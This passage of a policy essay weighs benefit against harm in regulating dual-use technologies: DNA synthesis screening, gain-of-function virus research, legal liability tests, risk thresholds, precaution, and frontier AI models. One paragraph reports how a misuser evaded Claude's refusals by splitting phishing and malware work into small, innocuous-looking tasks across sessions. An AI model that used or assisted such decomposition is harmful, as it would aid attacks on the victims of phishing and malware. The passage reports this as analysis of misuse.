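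Foreign suppliers limit what any one country's screening rules can achieve, and a third of gene-length suppliers are in China. Supporters of screening answer that foreign suppliers may adopt the rules to win customers. According to IFP, at least one German supplier adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This incentive works only on suppliers that want those customers. Zakaria and colleagues estimate a large net benefit even after allowing for some attackers who turn to suppliers outside the EU, and they estimate that wider adoption abroad would increase it by about half.

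Someone could also divide an order among several suppliers so that none sees the whole. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised this concern about the new American policy, which 王 reports he otherwise welcomed. Better software at each company cannot fully solve the problem, because competitors do not normally share customers' orders. Some in the industry have begun work on a clearinghouse to compare them. The price of a check does not include the risk of theft from this shared record, which would be a tempting target because researchers' unpublished designs are often commercially valuable.

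Screening also doesn't stop people from obtaining pathogens from nature or a laboratory's stocks. IFP considers live pathogens about as important to secure as synthetic DNA, and Gronvall notes that people can alter existing DNA without making it from scratch. People could switch to these routes, which limits what even perfect screening could prevent. Gronvall supports screening but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

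## Whether benefit and harm can be measured

The estimate that mandatory screening would return several pounds or euros for each one spent depends on the prices the researchers put on lives, delayed research and an attack that has never happened. Economists' standard methods for setting such prices work fairly well for ordinary products and common accidents, but much less well for new technologies and rare catastrophes.

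### Putting a value on benefit

Willingness to pay is the most that someone would give for a thing, and consumer surplus is that amount minus the price. Suppose a surveyor would pay up to £500 to find out whether a roof is sound, and a drone flight costs £100. Her surplus is £400. If drones disappeared, she could rent scaffolding for £350 and keep a surplus of £150. Drones are therefore worth £250 to her on this job, because their benefit is the surplus they add over the next-best alternative. In the formula for net benefit, *e* makes the same adjustment, since she would recover 37.5% of her surplus by switching to scaffolding. An analyst can start with £400 and apply *e*, or start with £250 and leave it out, but applying *e* to the £250 would count the scaffolding twice.

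Many general-purpose technologies are free to use, so economists can't estimate their value from a price. They can instead ask how much money people would accept to give something up. In experiments published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered to pay Facebook users to leave the service for a month, and the median user wanted $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. They also asked people to choose between hypothetical offers, and the median person wanted about $17,500 a year to give up all search engines. That is a large part of most people's income, so the answers are probably good evidence that search engines are very valuable, but not a reliable measure of their value.

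Willingness to accept is usually higher than willingness to pay. In 2002, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed studies comparing the two and found that willingness to accept was about seven times as high on average. A regulator who thinks users are entitled to a technology will ask what they would accept to lose it, while one who thinks users have to justify having it will ask what they would pay. These regulators can therefore get very different values for *B* from the same people. Both measures also give more weight to the rich, who can pay more and are less likely to accept a small sum.

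### Putting a value on harm

Analysts usually start estimating harm by multiplying a count of incidents by the average cost of each. The count can be badly wrong, as with defensive gun uses and blocked wiretaps. The average cost is easy to find for a stolen credit card but not for a death.

Governments measure the benefit of preventing deaths with the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from how much money people accept for taking small risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year, in return for $1,100 more in pay. The extra risk will cause one death on average, and the workers together receive $11 million, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation used when the FAA wrote its Remote ID rule. The British government uses around £2 million, so the same safety rule can pass a cost-benefit test in the US and fail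 one in Britain.

When harm is uncertain, analysts use the expected loss, which in the gene-synthesis example was one probability multiplied by one cost. When several outcomes are possible, they multiply each outcome's probability by its cost and add the results.

### The gain-of-function assessment

One of the most thorough attempts to compare benefit and harm concerned research on viruses. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, but in 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. Only 854 people were known to have caught natural H5N1 by 2016, but 52% of them died (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022, *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*). Supporters said the experiments showed which mutations to watch for in the wild.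 Critics feared that a modified virus would escape or that someone would copy the method.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It then hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits of such research. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the contract was worth $1.1 million and the December 2015 draft of the assessment was 1,001 pages long.

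Gryphon covered accidents as well as misuse. Rocco Casagrande, who led the work, describes the method in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016). For accidents, Gryphon multiplied the chance of an infection outside containment by the chance that the resulting outbreak would escape local control, then by the number of people a global outbreak would harm. The first figure came from fault trees, which diagram how small failures combine into an accident, and the other two came from models of how epidemics spread.

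Gryphon mostly reported how much riskier a modified virus was than its natural ancestor, not its absolute risk. Casagrande told the National Academies that most laboratory accidents begin with human error, that hardly anyone had recorded how often laboratory workers make mistakes, and that Gryphon had borrowed error rates from other industries. Inaccuracies in those rates largely cancel out when one risk is divided by another. For example, if scientists altered a seasonal flu strain so that people's immunity no longer recognised it, an outbreak would be two to three times as likely to escape local control and might kill ten times as many people. The risk would be 20 to 30 times as high as for the original strain, but that ratio doesn't show how large either risk is.

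Gryphon could not estimate how often an insider would steal a virus, so it calculated how often a theft or similar act would have to infect a member of the public to match the risk from accidents. It found that one such infection every 50 to 200 years would be enough, because laboratories monitor their workers' health and could isolate a sick one, while nobody would be monitoring a member of the public who had been secretly infected.

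Gryphon assessed benefit without numbers. Its staff collected the arguments for and against the research, interviewed scientists, and checked whether safer methods could deliver each claimed benefit. They concluded that making flu viruses grow better was the only near-term way to improve vaccine production. They found that the research had some unique benefits for studying how coronaviruses move between species, but that there were also usable alternatives. They did not estimate how likely a study was to lead to a better vaccine, or how many lives such a vaccine would save.

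The difference arises because an accident follows a known sequence of steps, while research pays off slowly and through other people's work. John Kadvany, a consultant on decision-making, told the US government's biosecurity advisers that it is hard to credit a benefit to any single event, according to the minutes in NSABB (2016). He suggested looking at near-term gains to science instead. These would be easier to observe, but nobody can weigh them against deaths without knowing what they will lead to.

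Both sides criticised the result at the same meeting. Tom Inglesby, then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, objected that Gryphon's account of the benefits mostly reflected the opinions of people who favoured the research. Gryphon replied that it had contacted researchers who used only other methods, but few had responded. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the H5N1 teams, said that the absolute risk was hypothetical, since nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the relevant viruses, and that Gryphon had ignored laboratories' extra precautions. Kanta Subbarao, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), thought Gryphon had understated the risk of not doing the research. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) covers only the chapter on accidents, because Klotz had less than a month to respond to the draft.

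Gryphon's draft compared modified pandemic viruses with the 1918 flu, which was so dangerous that few changes seemed to add much risk. Inglesby objected to treating the 1918 flu as the threshold of acceptable risk. Casagrande later reported that exposure to the 2009 pandemic strain had given many people some immunity to the 1918 virus, so the 1957 strain was now the riskiest natural one. Once Gryphon allowed for that immunity, making the 1918 virus more transmissible did appear to add risk. Casagrande also said that relative risks could show where more safety measures were needed, but not whether the research was worth the danger, because there was no agreement on how much danger was acceptable.

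NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group's draft, calls Gryphon's assessment thorough but notes that it did not put risks and benefits in comparable terms. The group proposed extra review before funding any study that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Reviewers would judge whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. In 2017 the government adopted a review process along these lines and lifted the funding pause.

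Measurement had improved little a decade later. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026). Four said the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments, and four said it had not. The literature GAO reviewed identified no outbreak that had definitely come from such research, though one expert blamed it for COVID-19.

By then, President Trump's May 2025 order had called for a stricter policy as well as a replacement for the gene-synthesis framework. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and prohibits federal funding for it. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research,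 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so at least some of the lost benefit may come from research with little pandemic risk.

### When a rare event dominates the total

A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 10 million people means 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths rise to 10,000, and if it is 1 in 100,000, they fall to 100. Any error in the probability changes the expected loss by the same factor. As with synthetic DNA, many years without the event would do little to show which probability is right.

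The size of the event is often just as uncertain. Evans and colleagues cite a range of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths for a flu pandemic as deadly as natural H5N1, although the modified strains were less deadly, at least in ferrets. The table shows how a hypothetical technology's expected loss changes if events a hundred times as deadly are only ten times as rare.

| Deaths in the event | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
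|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

Expected deaths total 11,110 a year, and 90% of them come from the last row, which people would know least about. An analyst working from past incidents would probably see only the first row or two.

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued, using climate change as his example, that such a total may not be finite. Scientists have limited data for estimating how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Weitzman showed that this kind of uncertainty can produce a "fat tail", in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Many economic models also assume that an extra unit of income becomes more valuable, without limit, as people approach having nothing. If the damage grows faster than the probability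 falls, the expected loss is infinite, and in theory society should give up almost everything to reduce the risk. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He did not think society should actually give up that much, but he argued that the answer depends on how analysts treat the worst outcomes, which ordinary cost-benefit studies tend to leave out.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in 2011 that the result holds only under special assumptions about the tail and the value of income. He also noted that people do not behave as if it were true, since they spend only modest sums on remote threats such as asteroids. Robert Pindyck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that society would pay only a limited amount to avoid even the worst outcome, which makes the expected loss finite. He added that climate change is one of several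 possible catastrophes, and nobody can spend most of their income on preventing each one.

These replies avoid the infinity, but the answer then depends on the limit someone chooses. In the table, if the worst possible event kills 10 million people, the total is 1,110, a tenth of what it is with a limit of 1 billion. Benefits as well as harms can have a fat tail, since a ban on virus research that slowed vaccine development would make the worst natural pandemics worse.

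Evans and colleagues worry about who makes the estimate. They accept that governments may sometimes have to censor dangerous research, but note that authoritarian governments routinely justify censorship by citing danger. An agency that uses its own estimate of a catastrophe to decide what to ban needs outside oversight, especially when nobody can check the estimate against events.

### What the records leave out

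Even for ordinary harms, the records are biased in one direction or the other. Benefits are often spread thinly over many people and go unrecorded, while harms make the news. Officials can identify a patient who dies from a newly approved drug but can rarely identify those who died because a good drug took too long to approve, so they have a reason to be too cautious. Hidden misuse biases the records towards benefit. A spy who copies a company's files leaves the originals in place, so the company may never know, and its satisfaction with the software still counts as a benefit.

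Past harm also reflects the restrictions already in force. Suppose a technology does 20 units of recorded harm a year under rules that prevent 80% of misuse. Without the rules it would do 100 units, so an argument for deregulation based on the record would underestimate the harm fivefold. The share of misuse prevented is also usually unknown. If it were 50%, the harm without the rules would be 40 units, and if it were 90%, 200 units. Fouchier's observation that there had been no recorded infections has the same weakness, since laboratories had been taking precautions all along. The record is evidence about research done with those precautions, not about the same research in a less careful laboratory.

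Future uses are even harder to include. Until May 2000 the US government made the civilian signal of its satellite navigation system less accurate so that enemies could not use it to aim weapons. An analyst weighing that restriction in 1990 could have counted sailors and surveyors, but not the billions of people who would later navigate by phone. Harmful uses also appear later. Apple started selling its AirTag tracker in 2021 to help people find lost keys, and stalkers soon began hiding them in victims' cars and bags. There's no general reason to expect the unknown benefits to be larger than the unknown harms, though a restriction that is easy to lift does less damage if a guess about which is larger turns out to be wrong.

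The people who benefit may also differ from those who are harmed. Stephen Eubank of Virginia Tech pointed out at the 2016 meeting that a pandemic endangers the whole world, while the benefits of the research may not reach everyone. Alta Charo, a law professor, suggested making those who impose a risk liable for the harm, or setting up funds for the most vulnerable. A net benefit means only that the winners gain more than the losers lose. Unless someone compensates the losers, they have good reason to reject the calculation even if its numbers are right.

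### Deciding with poor numbers

Poor numbers can still settle a decision if the answer is the same across the whole plausible range. If the lowest plausible estimate of the harm prevented is larger than the highest plausible estimate of the benefit lost, the restriction is worthwhile and there is no need for better data. When the ranges overlap, a regulator can turn to break-even analysis, as in the gene-synthesis example. If an event would do damage *D*, the general formula for the break-even yearly chance is

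*p* = ((1 − *e*)*bB* + *C*) ÷ ((1 − *d*)*aD*)

which is the cost of the restriction divided by the damage it would prevent if the event were otherwise certain.

A ban on experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible can be assessed by counting lives on both sides, which avoids putting a price on them. Seasonal flu kills up to 500,000 people a year, according to NSABB. Suppose the research improves vaccines enough to prevent one in a thousand of these deaths, or 500 a year. If safer methods and research abroad would recover 60% of this benefit after a ban, the ban would lead to 200 more deaths a year, assuming its running costs are negligible. Suppose also that an escaped virus would kill 10 million people, but half of the risk would move abroad with the research. The ban would then prevent 5 million deaths for every pandemic the research would have caused. It would therefore save lives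 on balance if the research had more than a 1 in 25,000 chance (200 ÷ 5 million) of causing a pandemic each year.

| Lives the research saves a year | Lives the ban costs a year | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 500 | 200 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The benefit figures are guesses, but they can be compared with experts' estimates of the risk. In 2014 Inglesby and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch put the chance of a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory works on such viruses. On those figures the ban passes the test in the first two rows, and the result in the third depends on which end of their range is right. Fouchier calculated that an outbreak from his own laboratory would happen less than once in 33 billion years, and on that figure the ban fails in every row. The estimates differ by a factor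 of more than three million, so measuring the benefit more exactly would not make the two sides agree. Better records of laboratory accidents might, and the NSABB working group recommended that the government consider collecting them.

Where there are no records, analysts can use structured methods to collect expert estimates. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts also answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, and those who judge their own uncertainty well get more weight. This helps to identify overconfident experts, but it cannot show who is right about an event that has never happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with good forecasting records how likely it was that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The specialists' median was 20% and the forecasters' was 9%, and months of debate did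 little to narrow the gap. Choosing the experts is also difficult, because those who know a technology best often work on it and would lose from a restriction.

A government can also try a restriction for a limited time. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years and ordered a study of the effects. The researchers found that the ban's effect on gun violence was probably too small to measure reliably, partly because people could still use the weapons they already owned. Congress let the ban expire in 2004. A temporary restriction works best as a test if officials decide beforehand what to measure and have data from before it starts.

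A trial restriction is too short to measure the chance of a rare catastrophe, but it can measure the benefit lost, because researchers and businesses immediately look for alternatives. The 2014–2017 pause on gain-of-function funding could have shown how much of the work other methods were able to replace. Subbarao complained in 2016 that Gryphon's assessment did not address the consequences of the pause.

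## Rules that decide without weighing benefit against harm

Rules that need fewer numbers are attractive when nobody can estimate benefit and harm well. American copyright judges, for example, ask whether a product has lawful uses, and nuclear regulators limit the chance of an accident. Such rules can lead to different decisions than weighing benefit against harm would, and the example of an imaginary machine illustrates where they differ.

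Suppose a company sells a desktop printer that makes small batches of almost any chemical. Each year, pharmacies, schools and laboratories get £1 billion of benefit from it, and other buyers print illegal drugs and poisons that do £100 million of harm. There is also a 1 in 20,000 chance each year that someone prints a nerve agent and kills 1,000 people. At about £2 million per life, the British government's figure, this adds only £100,000 a year to the expected harm, so the money columns below exclude it.

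| Restriction | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net benefit | Yearly chance of a nerve-agent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £0 | £0 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Built-in block on known drugs and poisons | £60m | £10m | £50m | 1 in 100,000 |
| Sale only to licensed laboratories and pharmacies | £90m | £300m | −£210m | 1 in 200,000 |
| Ban | £95m | £1,000m | −£905m | 1 in 400,000 |

On the balance, the block is worthwhile, but the licence and the ban are not.

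### A minimum of lawful use

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a video recorder that could copy their films from television. They sought damages and an order against its manufacture and sale. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). The Court borrowed a rule from patent law, which protects sellers of ordinary goods that some buyers use to infringe a patent. Under this rule, selling copying equipment does not make a company liable for its customers' infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

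Most owners used the Betamax to record a programme, watch it once and erase it. Some broadcasters welcomed this, and the majority considered it lawful but declined to say how much lawful use would be enough. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, wanted the trial court to find out what share of recording broke the law. He objected that almost any manufacturer could show that a copying machine was "capable" of lawful use. He also thought the majority had confused liability with its remedy, since a court could hold Sony liable and order it to pay royalties without taking the machine off the market.

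Two decades later, Grokster and StreamCast were giving away software that let people copy files from one another's computers. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously revived the studios' case without deciding whether the remaining 10% was enough lawful use to protect the companies. It looked instead at the companies' intent. Both had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright holders had already sued. Neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as people copied more. The Court held that anyone who distributes a device in order to promote infringement is liable for the infringement that results, whatever the device's lawful uses.

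The justices split over the 10% in separate opinions, which FindLaw reproduces. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for three justices, thought the evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdotal. Stephen Breyer, also writing for three, noted that only about 9% of Betamax recordings were of programmes whose owners were known not to object. He thought a similar share was enough if lawful use was likely to grow.

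Breyer also made the best argument for the rule, which is that inventors can know before they sell a product whether they risk ruinous damages, and judges do not have to predict which technologies will succeed. Nobody in the *Sony* case had mentioned video rental, which later became an industry, so a test that compared benefit with harm in 1984 would have left it out.

The Court narrowed liability further in March 2026, when it rejected a judgment of more than $1 billion that record companies had won against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after receiving over 160,000 notices of infringement. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, explains that a provider is now liable only if it encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement, and that knowing its customers infringe is not enough. Mann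 can imagine lawyers citing the ruling in disputes over AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended.

If judges applied the same rule to poisonings, the printer's maker would not be liable, because the machine has plenty of lawful uses. The maker would also have no duty to install the block, although the harm the block prevents is six times its cost. The rule depends on what uses a product has, regardless of how bad each misuse is, so a machine that can make nerve agents gets the same protection as a video recorder. That matters less if legislators are willing to act, because the rule determines only whether the seller must pay, and a government can still require the block.

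### A ceiling on harm

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

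The main attraction of a risk ceiling is that, once regulators have set it, a company can't exceed it by showing large benefits. Some ceilings also give large disasters extra weight. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. Under a benefit-to-harm balance, the two accidents would count as equally bad if the larger one were ten times rarer.

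For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest rules such as a limit on how many percentage points a system may add to the chance of criminals doing a stated amount of damage. They accept that nobody can yet estimate such chances reliably. Because abilities are easier to test than risks, they want developers to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. AI companies have adopted capability thresholds. The calculation by Anterola and colleagues, which turned a yearly limit on added harm into a maximum level of public access, comes closer to a usable limit.

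Koessler and colleagues would let regulators consider benefits when setting a limit, but developers could not use those benefits to justify exceeding it. The argument for considering benefits is that people reasonably accept more risk from more useful things, and that a limit set without regard to usefulness has no obvious basis. American nuclear regulators, for instance, compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal, the main alternative source of electricity. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, measuring benefit by company revenue.

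Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it leaves out much of the value of scientific advances. Developers would also have a reason to exaggerate their products' benefits, and the people who bear the risk may not share in the gains. Setting the risk limit in advance prevents a company from deciding after its tests that the risk was acceptable. But the company can still produce an artificially low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or that different assessors could each judge one step of an attack, so that none of them controls the overall estimate.

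Whether the printer is acceptable depends heavily on which country's limits apply. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, an event that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable above a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and acceptable below 1 in a million. The unrestricted printer falls between the two. Its maker would have to install the block but probably not support a licence, which would cost another £290 million to prevent another £30 million of harm. Weighing benefit against harm gives the same result. Under Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations, the same event is unacceptable above 1 in a billion, and even a ban would leave the chance 2,500 times too high. Neither country designed its limits for a product on sale everywhere, and Koessler and colleagues note that limits with a narrow scope should be stricter than broad ones.

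### Precaution

The precautionary principle holds that people should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it exists. Under its weak form, uncertainty is no excuse for delay. The version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro calls for cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential harm.

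The best argument for precaution is that harm is often proven only after it has happened. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. Waiting is especially dangerous when the harm can't be undone, as with the release of a virus, whereas a mistaken restriction can usually be lifted. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that thresholds should have a larger margin of safety when the harm is more consequential and irreversible.

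The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that restrictions carry risks too. If a government must not permit anything that might cause serious harm, it must not ban a medicine that might save lives, so the strong precautionary principle forbids both choices. People miss this, he argued, because they notice the danger of a new thing more readily than the danger of doing without it. Germany's closure of nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident is a likely example. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air more.

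Sunstein kept a narrower principle for catastrophes. When nobody can put a probability on the worst outcomes, he thought it could make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as that option doesn't impose too great a burden or create catastrophic risks of its own. The rule is reasonable for some tail risks, but deciding how great a burden is too great requires the kind of comparison the principle was meant to replace.

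Weak precaution leads to the same decision on the printer as the balance. Even if the 1 in 20,000 is only a guess, the government should require the block, which is cheap and pays for itself through the ordinary crime it prevents. Weak precaution rejects uncertainty as an excuse for postponing cost-effective measures, but it doesn't specify how much to spend. Under the strong form, nobody could sell the printer until its maker had shown that it could not produce a nerve agent, which would be nearly impossible. That would cost £1 billion a year to avoid an expected £100 million of harm. If rural pharmacies used the printers to make urgent medicines, patients would die without those medicines, and the strong form gives no reason to count their deaths for less than deaths from a nerve agent.

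### Rights and proportionality

In a proportionality test, a judge starts from a person's right and asks the government to justify interfering with it. The measure must have a legitimate aim. It must also be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that no gentler measure would achieve it as well. If the measure passes, the judge then asks whether the burden on the right is excessive compared with the gain. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union all use versions of this test.

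In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice applied a necessity test to a law that made telecommunications companies keep records of everyone's calls, messages and internet connections for between six months and two years. The judges accepted that the records could help the police investigate serious crime, but they struck the law down because including people with no connection to any crime went beyond what was strictly necessary.

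Leaving the weighing until last means that a useless or needlessly harsh measure fails before anyone has to put a value on privacy or on lives. The test also protects individuals from heavy burdens that would bring the majority only a small gain. The US Supreme Court went further in its gun cases, *Heller* and *Bruen*, by refusing to weigh the right to bear arms against public safety at all.

The necessity test is weak because a measure fails it only if a gentler one would achieve the aim as well. Banning the printer is suitable, since it would prevent 95% of the harm. The block is gentler but would prevent only 60%, so the ban strictly passes the necessity test and fails only at the final weighing. Many judges would reject the ban sooner by treating the block as good enough, but they would then be trading some safety for some freedom without calling it weighing.

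The test can give a different result from the balance when a measure produces a net gain by burdening a right. Suppose the printers also reported every job to the police, which would prevent another £15 million of harm, and users' loss of privacy were valued at £5 million. The measure would pass the balance. A court that followed *Digital Rights Ireland* might well reject it, because the reports would cover every chemistry teacher in the country, including those under no suspicion. Whether that is a strength of the test depends on whether £5 million was a sensible value for the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong.

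### Limits on the officials who weigh

Evans and colleagues worry about governments citing danger to justify censorship, and argue that simple cost-benefit reasoning makes it too easy to excuse excessive regulation. Even well-meaning regulators have the same reason to be too cautious as officials who approve drugs. If that caution led the office that licensed printers to double its estimate of the harm prevented and halve its estimate of the benefit lost, it would calculate a net gain of £30 million from the licence instead of a net loss of £210 million.

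Research is also lost without being forbidden, because scientists who cannot predict a regulator's judgement will avoid projects that might look dangerous. Evans and colleagues doubt that giving scientific freedom extra weight in the calculation would help much, because researchers would still have to guess how officials would apply that weight.

As part of their remedy, Evans and colleagues want a reviewing body that is independent of politicians facing election and whose staff have less reason to exaggerate danger. They contrast this with the NSABB, which advises the US government on biosecurity. The NIH coordinates that committee and can shape its membership, but also funds some of the research in question. In 2014 the NIH dismissed the committee's remaining original members as concern about gain-of-function research was growing. That example suggests a bias towards too little regulation,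 whereas Evans and colleagues mainly fear a bias towards too much, but an independent body would help with both.

They also want stricter review for more intrusive measures, modelled on how American judges treat censorship. Before suppressing a study, an agency would have to show that the measure was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, such as preventing a pandemic, and that no less restrictive measure would work. Withdrawing a grant might face an easier test. A temporary restriction can also be less intrusive than a permanent one. For example, researchers who had found a new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because there was no known antitoxin, then published it in 2015 once they knew that an existing antitoxin worked.

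Finally, Evans and colleagues would limit what officials may count as a danger, using an argument by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Reasonable people could agree to let a government ban instructions for making bombs, since the ban leaves them free to decide what to believe, but they could not agree to a ban on revolutionary politics, even if it prevented just as much violence. By the same reasoning, an agency could count the risk of a pandemic as a danger, but not political embarrassment from a finding about climate change.

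These safeguards would slow a regulator down, which is a drawback when a danger is urgent. Evans and colleagues partly allow for this. They would accept censoring a publication that could help someone kill billions of people, even if censorship had only a limited chance of containing the information.

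## Frontier models: what counts as benefit, harm and marginal risk

Whether a regulator weighs benefit against harm or applies a simpler rule such as a risk ceiling, someone first has to decide what to judge, which for a frontier model could be the whole model, one of its capabilities or a single request. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how much the choice matters.

| What the regulator judges | Benefit | Harm from misuse | Value ratio |
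|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | £10 billion a year | £300 million a year | 0.03 |
| Its ability to find exploitable flaws in software | £250 million a year | £200 million a year | 0.8 |
| One request to break into a named company's network without permission | None | £50,000 on average | No benefit to divide by |

The first row shows that people are better off with the model than without it, but not that the developer should leave the hacking ability alone, since that ability accounts for two-thirds of the harm and only a fortieth of the benefit. Removing it would cost £250 million and prevent £200 million of harm, so removal narrowly fails the test, and a slightly higher estimate of the harm would reverse the result. Honest users lose nothing if the single request is refused.

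The right unit for weighing benefit against harm is whatever the restriction acts on. A ban on release acts on the whole model, training a model not to help with hacking acts on a capability, and a filter acts on requests. The judges in the asbestos case made a similar point when they told the EPA to justify its ban product by product. A developer who defends a model's ability to help with hacking by citing all the students the model helps is using the wrong unit, and so is a critic who cites one appalling request as a reason to withdraw the model.

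Smaller units of assessment are not always better, because misusers can divide up their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who used Claude, the company's model, to build phishing pages and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into small tasks across many sessions. Most of those tasks, viewed individually, were ordinary web development. Assessing whole accounts can also mislead. A Russia-based group writing software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight only for ordinary freelance work.

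### What people gain from the models

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist sampled 1.58 million ChatGPT messages. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that 28.3% of the messages in the study asked for practical guidance, 28.1% for help with writing and 21.3% for information. About 70% were unrelated to work, and only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. The same three uses still led in 2026, although images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages.

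These figures leave out much of the most valuable use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical work. Message counts also measure activity rather than value. A message about correcting a birthday card counts the same as one about debugging a hospital's software, and a scam letter counts as help with writing.

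Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) valued AI chatbots as they had valued Facebook, by offering people money to stop using them. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, they asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 a month. Multiplied by about 115 million adult users and twelve months, this comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the July 2026 figure at $183 billion. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users.

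The median user wanted only about $11 a month to give up chatbots. If everyone valued them that little, the total benefit would be about $16 billion, so a minority of users accounts for most of it. A restriction that affects few people could eliminate a lot of the benefit if they are the heavy users.

The $172 billion estimate is too low in some respects. It caps the value of a month's access at $500, although 12 per cent of respondents refused to give up access for that amount. It also excludes companies' profits and any scientific discoveries that benefit people who never use a chatbot. In the other direction, respondents did not actually have to give up access, and the estimate does not subtract harms such as addiction or lost skills.

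The biggest difficulty for the test is that the survey measured the value of all chatbots together. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave similar values, and people who used several tools did not value them significantly more, which suggests that one chatbot can largely replace another. If so, withdrawing one model would cost American consumers far less than $172 billion, but the survey does not show how much they would lose by switching to the next best one.

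### What misusers do with them

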